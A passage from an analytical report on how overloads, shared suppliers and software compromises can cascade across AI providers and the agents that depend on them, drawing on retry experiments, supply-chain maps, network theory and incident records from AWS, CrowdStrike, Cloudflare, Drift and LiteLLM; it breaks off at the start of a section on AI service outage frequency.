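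By then the survivors' own customers are retrying as well. If every request is sent r times, the condition becomes

r·[1 + f·s/(1 − s)] ≤ 1 + α.

With r = 3 and α = 0.25, this fails even when f is zero. A provider could therefore run normally for months with 25% headroom but be unable to recover by itself after a temporary overload triggers the retries.

### Overload that outlasts its trigger

Engineers call this a metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a framework in which a vulnerable system handles its normal load but has too little spare capacity to absorb a shock. A trigger overloads the system, and a sustaining effect, such as retries, keeps it overloaded and doing mostly useless work after the trigger has gone.

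*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of a vulnerable state. A database can answer 300 requests per second. A cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so the whole service can take 3,000 per second. If the cache fails, the database gets ten times as many requests as it can handle. Operators accept such risks because running everything with enough spare capacity would cost far more.

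Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and described 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Retries sustained more than half of them. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs made up about 45% of the triggers, and about 35% of the incidents involved a surge in load, which a rival's failure would cause. Most outages lasted hours, and the longest lasted three days. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade were metastable failures. The researchers had to judge many cases from brief descriptions, and companies seldom publish reports on small failures, so these figures describe severe cloud outages rather than all overloads.

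Zhang and Wang tested whether the same thing happens to a server that runs a language model. They ran vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, on one graphics processor and sent it requests at 60% of its capacity. They raised the rate to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, then returned it to 60% for 12 minutes. The simulated customers gave up on any attempt that took longer than 120 seconds and, when retries were on, tried up to three more times.

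| Retries | Server stops work on abandoned requests | Share of requests answered after the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Off | No | 72–75% in the main model, with full recovery in 8 to 9 minutes |
| On | No | 0% in all three models |
| On | Yes | 13–38% across the three models, without recovery |

If requests arrive at 60% of capacity and each is attempted four times, the load reaches 2.4 times capacity. In the main model, the server kept finishing work at nearly its full rate, but that work was for customers who had already given up.

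This arithmetic suggests that if software makes up to A attempts, each using as much computing as a successful request, retries can sustain an overload whenever α is below roughly A − 1. OpenAI's library makes up to three attempts by default, so retries can sustain an overload at any headroom below about 200%. However, the library waits longer by default than the customers in the experiment did. It allows up to 600 seconds for each new piece of an answer, so an answer that keeps arriving never times out.

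The shock also has to be large enough. After a surge to 1.5 times capacity, all three models recovered despite the retries. That surge left a backlog the server could clear in about 54 seconds, well within the 120-second limit. The surge to 2.7 times capacity left a backlog of about 182 seconds. A surge to twice capacity left a backlog of about 107 seconds, and one of the three models failed to recover, but Zhang and Wang ran each of these cases only once.

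This suggests that the length of an outage matters in the invented market. If the largest provider fails and all its demand moves, the surviving providers receive about 1.45 times their capacity, and their backlog reaches 120 seconds after about four and a half minutes. If half the demand moves, the backlog takes about 16 minutes to reach that level. A shorter outage might slow the survivors for a while but leave them able to recover. This calculation assumes that they queue every request and refuse none.

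### Keeping retries under control

The third row of the table shows that stopping work on abandoned requests is not enough. In recorded runs of the main model, retries waited in the queue for almost their full 120 seconds. The server typically started on a retry less than half a second before it timed out, then stopped when it did, and the customer sent the request again to the back of the queue. The server did 79–85% of its work on prompts for requests it later dropped.

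A retry budget limits retries to a fixed fraction of new requests. Zhang and Wang set it at 10%, which caps total load at 1.1 times normal, so 10% headroom is enough instead of 200%. With this budget, all three models recovered, but the main model answered only 51–54% of the requests that arrived during the surge, about as many as with no control.

An alternative is to connect each retry to the original request if the server is still working on it. This method, called coalescing, answered every request from the surge onwards, though some answers arrived late. It failed when the server stopped work as soon as a customer disconnected, because the retry then had nothing to join. An agent that cannot finish its task without the answer would benefit more from coalescing than from a retry budget.

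Load shedding means refusing some requests so that the server can complete others. Operators used it in more than 55% of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied. In one of Zhang and Wang's tests, refusing new requests when 100 were already in the system restored service, but only 41% of the requests from the surge were answered. With a similar limit at the proxy in front of the server, handling the newest requests first raised that share to 93–94%, because those customers were still waiting.

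Exponential backoff makes software wait longer after each failed attempt, and a random delay keeps many clients from retrying at the same moment. Pandey and Singh (2026) saw the need for both in *ContinuityBench*, when they tested a system that switches conversations between providers. They work for Metriqual, which builds such a system. When 100 conversations switched at once to a version of Google's Gemini limited to 15 requests per minute, most got an error and tried again exactly two seconds later. A hundred clients retrying every two seconds send up to 3,000 requests per minute. The backup stayed unavailable, and the test system crashed.

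Pandey and Singh changed the wait after failed attempt number a, counting from zero, to

min(30, 2^a + a random number between 0 and 1) seconds.

They call backoff with a random delay necessary and sufficient to solve the problem. But their reported results come from runs with Anthropic as the backup instead of Gemini, so those results do not show that better timing alone would have been enough. Even with perfectly spaced requests, 100 conversations would have taken almost seven minutes to get through a limit of 15 per minute. *FailureAtlas* (2026) lists the same failure, but its evidence is this experiment.

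*FailureAtlas* also recommends circuit breakers, which stop sending requests to a provider that keeps returning errors, giving it a chance to recover. In a gateway with automatic failover, though, a circuit breaker may also move all the traffic to the backup at once, which raises f. Moving traffic in stages would give operators time to see whether the backup can handle the load.

Providers can also degrade their service, for example by using a smaller model or giving shorter answers. If this halves the computing that moved requests need, the remaining providers in the invented market can handle 61% of the largest provider's demand instead of 31%.

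All these controls work better if operators can see an overload coming, but ordinary measurements may not show it. vLLM's standard counter of processed text missed between a fifth and two thirds of the text the server had accepted, because it counts a prompt only when the answer begins. Software that used this counter to decide when to add servers would have added too few. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models with simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable, and *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simpler model for the same purpose. A provider could apply these methods to its own systems, but outsiders lack the necessary data.

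### How agents differ from human users

A person who gets an error may try again a few times, switch to another chatbot or stop for a while. An agent's software usually repeats the request within seconds, following preset rules. Many agents use the same libraries with the same default settings, so they may retry at nearly the same time. During an overload, agents therefore probably have a higher r than people and send requests in sharper bursts.

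Measurements are scarce. *HiveMind* (2026) tested simulated coding agents that called a mock AI service with rate limits, which cap the number of requests per minute. Groups of five agents had no trouble. In groups of ten or more, 72–100% of agents failed when they made calls without coordination, compared with 0–18% when a scheduler spaced the calls out. The scheduled work took longer. These results show that a few agents can exhaust a shared limit, but the researchers chose the limits and error rates and did not compare agents with people.

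Switching may be close to all or nothing for each agent. Gateways such as LiteLLM, Portkey and OpenRouter can move a request to another provider automatically, so f could be close to 1 for agents behind a correctly configured gateway. An agent tied to one provider's API moves no requests until an engineer changes it, as Ticong (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. The average f for a provider's agents would therefore rise if more companies followed the usual advice to set up failover.

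A moved request can also take more computation to answer. Providers often store the processed form of a prompt's opening to avoid processing it again. An agent in the middle of a task sends a long history with each call, and the backup has none of it stored. If a prompt has 12,000 tokens (pieces of words) and the usual provider has 10,000 of them stored, the backup has six times as much text to process. In the failover condition, the extra processing has the same effect as a higher r.

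Agents' requests can also be easier to delay than those of people in the middle of a conversation. Software can obey an instruction to wait ten minutes, and an agent that tests code overnight can pause until morning with little harm. Providers and gateways could therefore delay less urgent work during an outage.

### Have switching users overloaded a rival?

The clearest documented case of shifted load happened within one provider. OpenAI reported that a routing change had sent far more ChatGPT traffic than intended to a small part of its capacity, overloading it. Some users got errors for about 40 minutes until engineers undid the change. The mechanism was the same as in the failover condition, except that no customers had moved between companies.

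The outages of 4 June 2024 are a popular example of users switching between companies. ChatGPT was down from 06:49 to 11:10 UTC and again from 14:14 to 17:07. Claude, Perplexity and Gemini also appeared to have problems that day, and Israel Hayom's *Users report ChatGPT, Claude AI, Perplexity suffer major glitches* (2024) said Claude and Perplexity were back about an hour later. DailyAI (2024) reported a 60% jump in searches for alternatives to ChatGPT and suggested that ChatGPT users had strained the other services.

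That explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. A 60% rise in searches could come from a small number of people, and DailyAI also mentioned a simple technical fault and an attack on ChatGPT as possible causes. Neither Anthropic nor Perplexity appears to have published a cause or any traffic figures.

The day's events are better evidence of overload within ChatGPT. OpenAI (2024) explained that surges from the software managing its connections had made a database unavailable. Restarting the main database server did not help. Engineers eventually blocked all traffic to ChatGPT, switched to a second database and let users back in gradually. OpenAI then added exponential backoff and improved its load shedding. The need to remove all load before the system could recover fits the description of a metastable failure, although OpenAI did not use that term.

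During another ChatGPT outage, on 10 June 2025, searches for the Chinese model DeepSeek rose by 109% and for Claude by 95%, according to Digital Watch's *Deepseek searches soar after ChatGPT outage* (2025). This supports the idea that people look for substitutes immediately, but it doesn't show how many people used them or how much load they added to rival services.

The strongest case involves users who switched for political reasons. On 2 March 2026, Claude's website and apps failed, and Anthropic said it had faced "unprecedented demand" over the previous week. Carrier Management (2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to deploy its models on the US Defense Department's classified network, some users were calling for people to cancel ChatGPT, and Claude had topped Apple's App Store for several days. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* says the influx of users "may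 help explain" the outage.

This suggests that customers who leave one provider can strain another, although Anthropic did not say how many of its new users came from ChatGPT. Claude had also been growing quickly for months, and its number of free users had risen more than 60% since January. The new users arrived over days, whereas failover can move traffic in seconds, which leaves no time to add servers. Companies that had built Claude into their own systems were largely unaffected, so the outage probably stopped few of their agents.

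For the overlapping outages of 3 September 2026, Mathrubhumi found no verified evidence that users leaving Claude had brought down ChatGPT.

The large AI providers do not publish their spare capacity, and it is hard to estimate from their rate limits, which restrict what one customer may send rather than what the provider can handle in total. For example, the limit of 15 requests per minute in Pandey and Singh's tests applied to a free account. Such limits may protect a provider from a sudden surge in requests, but they also prevent a company with a small backup account from moving all its agents there.

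A company can check its own limit by temporarily removing its main model and seeing whether its agents finish their work on the backup, as Ticong recommends. But passing this test on an ordinary day doesn't establish that the backup would cope if thousands of other companies switched to it the same morning.

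## Dependency structures that carry failures across organisations

When a provider fails, the number of companies that switch to a backup at the same time depends on how many rely on that provider, either directly or through another supplier. Earlier maps of these relationships each covered a single platform or family of models, but one published in November 2026 covers much more of the industry.

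### A map of who supplies whom

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts with 36 large model providers, including OpenAI, Alibaba, Nvidia and Mistral. For each month from November 2022 to October 2026, the study's software searched Google for each provider's name together with words such as "partnership" or "acquisition". A language model then read the pages and recorded every relationship it found, including its type, direction and whether it was in place or only planned.

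The search produced over 13,000 public documents that mention about 9,700 organisations. After merging duplicate names and dropping organisations that rarely appeared, the researchers had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 relationships, counting each relationship once for every month in which documents mention it. Of the 50 records they reviewed by hand, 45 were right in every detail they checked, one had the wrong status, and four could not be checked against a source.

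Many of these relationships are investments or partnerships, which would not carry an outage. The following figures cover only cases where one organisation supplies another with a product or service:

| Organisation | Supply links | Organisations within two steps downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 426 | 1,019 |
| Microsoft | 331 | 952 |
| OpenAI | 311 | 852 |
| Nvidia | 275 | 1,017 |
| Anthropic | 236 | 924 |
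| Amazon | 198 | 1,018 |
| Hugging Face | 140 | 942 |

Amazon has fewer than half as many links as Google but reaches nearly the same number of organisations in two steps. A supplier with one well-connected customer reaches all of that customer's customers at the second step. This is a good reason to look beyond direct suppliers, but it is also easy to read too much into the second column, because a company that sells OpenAI something inessential counts the same as one that runs its servers.

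Cen and colleagues also ranked organisations by how far upstream they are, using SpringRank, a method that works even when supply links form loops. The chipmaker TSMC came first, and the rest of the top six were chip designers and companies that rent out computing power, such as Groq and Crusoe. US government bodies, Uber and Salesforce were near the bottom.

### How concentrated the map is

The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the companies' squared shares. Here a company's share is its share of documented relationships, not of revenue or traffic. The reciprocal, 1/HHI, is the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same HHI.

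| Part of the map | Companies | Relationships held by the top 10% | 1/HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relationships | 3,677 | 80% | 51 |
| Supply | 1,705 | 79% | 40 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 86% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 38 |

The calculation that gives computing the equivalent of eighteen equal suppliers counts customers as companies too. If one supplier served twelve customers and there were no other relationships, the supplier would hold only half of the total, because each relationship is counted once for the supplier and once for the customer. 1/HHI would then be 3.7, although all twelve customers would stop if the supplier did. The figures are useful for comparing parts of the map, of which computing is the most concentrated, but they do not show how many suppliers customers can choose from.

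Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising. The share held by the top tenth of companies has grown since the end of 2023, but so has 1/HHI, which by their definition indicates less concentration. Both can rise when many small companies join, because the top tenth of a longer list contains more companies. For cascades, the size of the largest suppliers matters more than the number of small ones, and it is unclear how that size is changing.

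To look for chokepoints, the researchers sorted the organisations into communities that deal mostly with each other, then counted how many neighbours each organisation has in other communities. Google has 574, OpenAI 496 and Microsoft 459. In computing and hardware, Nvidia has 165, more than three times as many as AMD, which is second. The researchers conclude that the network is sensitive to the failure of these companies.

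The data don't fully support that conclusion, because they show which organisations deal with each other but not which would stop operating without the other. If Nvidia closed for a week, agents would keep running on the chips it has already sold, but if a cloud company's login service failed for an hour, many agents would stop at once. News articles rarely mention which suppliers are necessary, which are substitutes or how much capacity each one provides.

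The coverage is also uneven. The searches used English and a San Francisco location, and could not find private contracts. About 80% of the relationships each rest on a single document. The map is most complete near the 36 starting companies, none of which mainly sells a gateway. It probably also misses most free software, because companies seldom announce that they have installed a library, although compromises have already spread between companies through such components.

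### Which models agents use

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the best public data on which models agents use. It documents 30 prominent general-purpose agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. Nearly all rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Apart from the makers of those models, only Chinese developers run their own.

Nine of the 30 agents explicitly let users choose between model providers, but they may not switch automatically during an outage. One of the others, HubSpot's Breeze, supports only OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues warn that an outage or a safety problem at one of the three big developers could affect many products at once.

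Twenty of the agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A shared standard creates a weaker dependency than a shared service, because it has no central server that could go down. A flaw in widely copied software that implements the standard could still expose many companies, much as the PHP flaws did.

The index counts each product once, however much work it does, so a product with a hundred million users has the same weight as one with a hundred thousand. It leaves out agents that only write code, agents that serve one profession, and agents that companies build for internal use. It was also almost a year old by December 2026. The finding that three families dominate may still hold, but the index cannot provide the market shares that the failover condition requires.

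### Twelve organisations, five structures

A small invented example shows what these counts of models can leave out. Twelve organisations each run agents on their own server. Every agent also needs a model, and every model needs a cloud. In the structures with three models, each model serves four organisations. Each component that can fail (a server, model, cloud or gateway) is a node in the dependency graph.

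The table gives the number of organisations that stop when one node fails. "Random" is the average over all nodes. The last two columns apply if every organisation can switch to any of the three models and the remaining models have enough spare capacity.

| Structure | Worst node | Random node | Worst node, with switching | Random node, with switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate suppliers: 12 models on 12 clouds | 1 | 1.00 | – | – |
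| One shared model on one cloud | 12 | 2.57 | – | – |
| Three models on separate clouds | 4 | 2.00 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Three models on one cloud | 12 | 2.25 | 12 | 1.50 |
| Three models on separate clouds, behind one gateway | 12 | 2.53 | 12 | 1.26 |

For example, the structure with three models on one cloud has 16 nodes. Twelve are servers whose failure stops one organisation each, three are models whose failure stops four each, and one is a cloud whose failure stops all twelve. The average number of organisations stopped per node failure is (12 × 1 + 3 × 4 + 12)/16 = 2.25.

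Average downtime is fairly similar across the structures, but the worst cases differ more. Suppose every node is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody can switch. An organisation is then down for about 26 hours a year in each of the first four structures, because it always needs one server, one model and one cloud. The gateway adds a fourth node, which raises the figure to 35 hours.

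The time when all twelve are down together varies much more. It is about 17.5 hours a year with one shared model, 8.8 hours with three models on one cloud, and a quarter of a second with three models on separate clouds. The last figure holds only if the routes from model to cloud fail independently. If 1% of the failures on each route affected all three routes at once, the shared downtime would be about ten minutes a year.

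A regulator who asked the twelve organisations which model they use would get the same answers in all three structures with three models. Each model would have a third of the market, so 1/HHI calculated from these shares alone would be 3. Asking about clouds as well would reveal the shared cloud but not the shared gateway. Each layer's supplier count is correct, but the number of routes that can fail separately is only as large as the smallest count among the layers everyone needs.

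Companies are often in this position without knowing it. One record in Cen and colleagues' data describes ByteDance as using OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence, so a fault at either OpenAI or Microsoft could interrupt that service. Customers who used Cloudflare as an alternative to Google Cloud in June 2025 still depended on an underlying layer that the two services shared. A gateway is also a shared layer, placed in front of the models, and companies often add one so that they can switch between models.

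Switching at the gateway still lowers the average loss from 2.53 organisations to 1.26, because a failed model or cloud no longer stops anyone. If each of the twelve organisations ran its own switching software, the worst single failure would stop one of them instead of all twelve. But if they all installed the same software, a bad release could still reach them all.

### Hubs and random failures

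In the structure with one shared model, 12 of the 14 nodes each stop only one organisation when they fail, so a random failure has an 86% chance of being minor. An attacker who targets the model or the cloud, however, stops every organisation.

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási removed nodes from simulated networks with a few hubs and measured the average distance between the remaining nodes. Removing a random 5% made practically no difference, but removing the best-connected 5% doubled the distance. On a map of the internet, removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it.

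The reassuring part of the result holds only if every node is equally likely to fail and damage means longer or broken paths through the network. Neither condition fits agents well. Big providers often have faults (OpenAI had 14 incidents in January 2026), so a hub can fail without being attacked. And an agent whose model is down gains nothing from short paths to other agents. The warning about hubs applies more directly to agents than to the networks in the experiment, because a hub's customers stop immediately unless they have a substitute.

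### Links that absorb small shocks and spread large ones

Links between organisations can also limit damage. Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi proved this for banks in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015). When a bank in their model loses more than it can absorb, it passes the rest of the loss to its creditors by repaying them less than it owes. Whether more links help depends on the size of the shock.

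Take twelve banks that can each absorb a loss of 1, with one bank suffering the initial loss. The number of banks that default is:

| Who lends to whom | Initial loss of 7.5 | Initial loss of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank borrows from one other, in a ring | 7 | 12 |
| Every bank borrows from all the others | 1 | 12 |
| Two separate groups of six, fully linked inside | 6 | 6 |

In the fully linked network, the first bank absorbs 1 and passes on 6.5, which is only 0.59 for each of the other eleven. If the initial loss is 15, each of them receives 1.27 and defaults. The fully linked network is the most stable when the loss is below the banks' combined cushions, which total 12 here. Above that, it and the ring are the least stable. The theorem applies to equal banks that each lend as much as they borrow, and whose debts to each other are large compared with their cushions.

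When an AI provider fails and its load shifts to other providers, their spare capacity absorbs the load much as a bank's capital absorbs losses. Spreading the failed provider's customers across many others works until their total spare capacity runs out. The analogy is imperfect because an overloaded provider can refuse extra requests, whereas a bank cannot refuse a loss on money it has already lent.

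The theorem does not describe the link between a provider and the companies that depend on it, because an outage does not shrink when more customers share it.

### Long supply chains

Matthew Elliott, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Leduc studied a different danger in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (2022). In their model, a firm needs m different inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. Each supply relationship works with probability u, and the suppliers have suppliers of their own. If W_d is the chance that a firm with d layers of suppliers beneath it can operate, then

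W_d = [1 − (1 − u × W_(d−1))^n]^m, with W_0 = 1.

The inner part is an OR over the suppliers of one input, and the power m is an AND over the inputs. With two inputs and two suppliers for each, the formula gives:

| Relationships that work (u) | Firms operating, 4 layers | 10 layers | 15 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 86% | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 78% | 42% | under 0.1% |

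In a chain of unlimited depth, the edge is at u = 27/32, or about 84%. The share of firms that can operate drops from 79% just above the edge to zero just below it. Unlike the collapse in interdependent percolation, this one can happen without failures passing back and forth, but only if firms need more than one input. If each firm needs only one, output declines gradually. Elliott and colleagues also showed that firms' own spending decisions can keep a whole network close to the edge, because each firm ignores the losses of companies further down the chain.

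The services that agents use while running seem far from this edge, because perhaps four or five layers separate an application from its data centre and each link is up well over 99% of the time. The model also assumes that separate suppliers fail independently, with no shared supplier beneath them, but Cen and colleagues' map suggests that they do share suppliers. The theorem better suits the manufacture of chips and data-centre equipment, which has many more stages. A break there would slow capacity growth over months.

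### The Drift thefts

The theory above mostly covers parties that stop working, but compromises have also spread between companies through shared components. In August 2025 an attacker stole data from many companies through Drift, a chat product sold by the software firm Salesloft. Companies using Drift had connected it to other systems, including their customer records at Salesforce. For each connection, Drift held an access token, a digital key that let it into the system on the company's behalf.

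Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), investigators at Google, give the main first-hand account in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. They report that the attacker used compromised tokens to export data between about 8 and 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. The investigators found no flaw in Salesforce's platform. A week later they learned that the attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

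The number of victims is uncertain. Larsen and colleagues mention "numerous" companies but give no total. The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that 22 companies had confirmed an impact, while CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* gives a higher figure. To calculate the share of Drift's customers affected, a modeller would also need to know how many customers Drift had.

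Drift's customers did not all suffer the same loss. The software company Elastic (2025) found that its Salesforce records were untouched but one email account had been exposed. The response affected customers more evenly than the theft did, because revoking every token cut off companies whether or not they had lost data. Salesforce also disabled its connection with Salesloft, and Drift went offline for a time. SecurityWeek (2025) reported that the connection returned on 7 September. Containing a compromise of a shared component can therefore cause a second common-cause failure.

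### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a free library that developers use as a gateway to many models. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two LiteLLM releases that contained malware for stealing passwords and keys. Developers usually install LiteLLM from PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), users downloaded the two releases more than 119,000 times before PyPI blocked them, 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload.

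LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the download count better, because 40 minutes at the normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute would produce only 68,000. None of these figures measures the number of victims, since one company's automated systems may download a library hundreds of times a day.

The compromise passed through several organisations:

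1. Attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran when preparing its software for release.
2. The compromised scanner exposed LiteLLM's publishing keys, which the attackers used to upload the two releases.
3. Companies installed those releases, either directly or because an agent framework they used installed LiteLLM automatically.
4. The malware collected the companies' own passwords and keys.

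In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain that every step of the release process ran in one shared environment, which gave the scanner access to keys it did not need. They have since begun to segment the process by separating the steps. PyPI traces the compromise of another package, telnyx, to the same scanner. It also warns that attackers can use stolen keys to compromise more packages and then steal keys from those packages' users. Such an attack spreads between software projects by contagion, and the users of each project suffer a common-cause failure.

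Many LiteLLM users avoided the malware because they used the hosted service or the official packaged version, or had pinned the version they installed. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations were set to take the latest release. In *LiteLLM Hack*, FutureSearch counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on LiteLLM and found that 88% would have accepted the two bad releases. PyPI suggests waiting a few days before installing new releases, which would have kept both out, though security fixes would need an exception.

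One confirmed victim is Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) states that the malware let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and that the intruder downloaded personal data. The intruder still had access days after PyPI had blocked the releases, and withdrawing a compromised library does not cancel the keys it has already stolen. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, but neither PyPI nor LiteLLM has published a count.

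### Needing a supplier and trusting it

Salesloft and LiteLLM were hubs in the sense that their software had access to many companies' systems, though neither is among the 15 best-connected organisations in Cen and colleagues' rankings. An outage at a supplier affects those who need it, whereas a compromise can affect everything the supplier has access to. The attacker reached companies' Salesforce records through Drift, but a graph of needs would have no edge from those records to Drift, because they work without it.

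Suppose all twelve organisations in the example connect the same optional chat tool to their customer records. If the tool goes down, their agents keep working and the outage figures do not change, but if an attacker steals the tool's keys, all twelve can lose data. More links dilute losses among banks, but they do not dilute this kind of loss, because an attacker who copies one company's data can still take just as much from the next.

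Substitutes reduce the risk of an outage but can increase the risk of a compromise. A company that can switch between three models loses service only if all three fail. But if it installs a separate library for each model, malware in any one library can steal the company's keys. If each library has an independent 1% chance of being compromised per year, using three libraries instead of one raises the company's annual risk from 1% to about 3%. The substitutes therefore act as an OR for outages, because one working model is enough, but closer to an AND for compromises, because every library has to be safe.

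In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect another kind of failure to grow as companies' agents deal with each other directly. Such failures could emerge from the agents' interactions and fall outside any one company's controls. The Drift and LiteLLM compromises instead spread through stored keys and automatic installation, which any connected software can have, so they are evidence about shared components rather than about agents persuading each other.

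A dependency graph needs separate edges for outages and for compromises, even between the same two companies. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 software packages, including the library that the French developer Mistral provides for using its models. LiteLLM connects its users to Mistral's models, so a company-level map would link the two. But LiteLLM (2026) explained that its code sends requests straight to Mistral's service and never installs Mistral's library, so the malware could not reach it through the library. An outage of Mistral's service would still have stopped those requests.

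## Calibrating the models with outage records

To forecast anything, a cascade model of AI services needs numbers for how often and how long providers fail, the common-cause share β, the probability that a fault passes from one agent to another, providers' headroom, the share of a failed provider's demand that moves elsewhere, and the size of the worst outages. Nagaraj and Lee, who chose their numbers for illustration, write that "calibration to deployment and market telemetry is the central open problem".

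Public records cover the frequency and length of outages fairly well, but they cover other details poorly. Three large outages are useful for calibration even though none began at an AI provider, because the companies involved explained them in detail.

### AWS, 19–20 October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had this outage in Northern Virginia, its most popular region. The steps below follow AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, with times in Pacific Daylight Time.

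1. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. An automated system keeps its internet addresses up to date: one program writes plans, and three independent copies of another program apply them. One copy fell far behind and applied an old plan over a new one. It had checked that its plan was the newest, but that check was out of date by then.
2. A second copy had just applied the newest plan and was deleting very old ones, including the one the first copy had just applied. At 11:48 PM this left DynamoDB's main address in the region empty. The automation could not repair the damage, so engineers did it by hand and had restored the addresses by 2:25 AM.
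3. The system that launches new servers has to keep renewing a lease on each physical machine, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. Leases had been expiring since 11:48 PM. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew them, but there were so many that renewals timed out and rejoined the queue. From 4:14 AM engineers limited new requests and restarted the system's machines, and by 5:28 AM it had renewed every lease.
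4. New servers then started without working network connections, because the system that distributes network settings had its own backlog. It caught up at 10:36 AM.
5. Load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, tested new servers that did not yet have their network settings. The tests failed and later passed, so the load balancers kept removing servers and putting them back. This overloaded the testing system and set off automatic failovers that took working capacity out of service. Engineers switched those failovers off at 9:36 AM.

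AWS gives 2:20 PM as the end of the event, about 14 and a half hours after it began. The DynamoDB repair took 2 hours and 37 minutes, or 18% of that time. A cascade model that restores every customer as soon as its supplier recovers would predict that this outage ended before 3 AM. Step 3 accounts for most of the difference. It has the pattern of a metastable failure, in which an overload continues after its trigger is gone. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it.

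Two of the safeguards contributed to the outage, although modelers usually treat redundancy as harmless. For resilience, AWS ran three copies of the program that applies plans, and the fault came from an interaction between two of them. The automatic failovers in step 5 removed healthy load balancers.

The outage's effects also depended on what each customer was doing. Servers that were already running stayed healthy. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those copies, though updates to and from Northern Virginia lagged. But for about an hour and a half, users of AWS's Redshift database in every region could not run queries with one common type of login, because Redshift looked up those users in Northern Virginia.

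CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million. The estimate comes from a model rather than a count of claims, and the top of the range is about 15 times the bottom.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent customers' machines a faulty configuration file. The file made the software look for a 21st input value when it had only 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but crashed machines often could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Staff had to restart many machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand. The number of connected Windows machines took about ten days to return to 99% of its usual level.

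Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That percentage is the share of the population that a fault reaches in the common-shock model. It understates the disruption, because CrowdStrike's customers included many airlines, banks and hospitals. The file did not crash machines that were switched off during those 78 minutes or ran an older version of the software.

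Many customers had delayed new versions of the program to avoid this sort of accident. That did not protect them, because configuration files arrived separately and customers could not delay them. A company that keeps its agents on a fixed version of a model may have the same problem if the provider changes the servers or filters around that model.

Parametrix, which models and insures cloud outages, also used modelling to estimate that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses and that insurance would cover only 10–20% of them.

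### Cloudflare, November 2025

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database. A query then returned duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's software uses to recognise bots. The file exceeded a built-in limit, and the software that handles web traffic crashed on machines across the network.

Errors began at about 11:20 UTC. Cloudflare regenerated the file every five minutes, and at first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated. The network repeatedly recovered and failed again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. They restored most traffic at 14:30 by installing an old file, and all services were normal by 17:06.

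Users had trouble reaching both ChatGPT and Claude, so this outage is a rare, well-explained example of a common cause disrupting two competing AI services. It affected people using the websites most. An agent that reaches a model through another network route could have kept working.

Cloudflare's older traffic software kept running but failed to calculate bot scores. It gave every visitor a zero, so customers whose rules blocked low-scoring visitors turned away real people. A monitor that looked only for error codes would have missed this part of the incident.

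| Event | Time until the original fault was fixed | Time until nearly everything worked |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 2 h 37 min | 14 h 32 min |
| CrowdStrike | 1 h 18 min | about 10 days |
| Cloudflare | 3 h 10 min | 5 h 46 min |

For each outage, a modeller needs to know how long it lasted for the supplier and how long it lasted for the supplier's customers. The difference was largest in the CrowdStrike outage, where people had to repair machines one at a time. People might also have to fix agents one at a time if they stop halfway through payments or code changes, although nobody has published figures on this.

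### How often AI services fail

Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected the status pages of eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI for *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, the first long-term study of AI services. The records begin between 2021 and 2023, depending on the service, and run to August 2024. The last two columns below measure how often each service had problems. The first of these is the average length of an incident divided by the average time between incidents, and the second comes from the outage minutes on the status pages.

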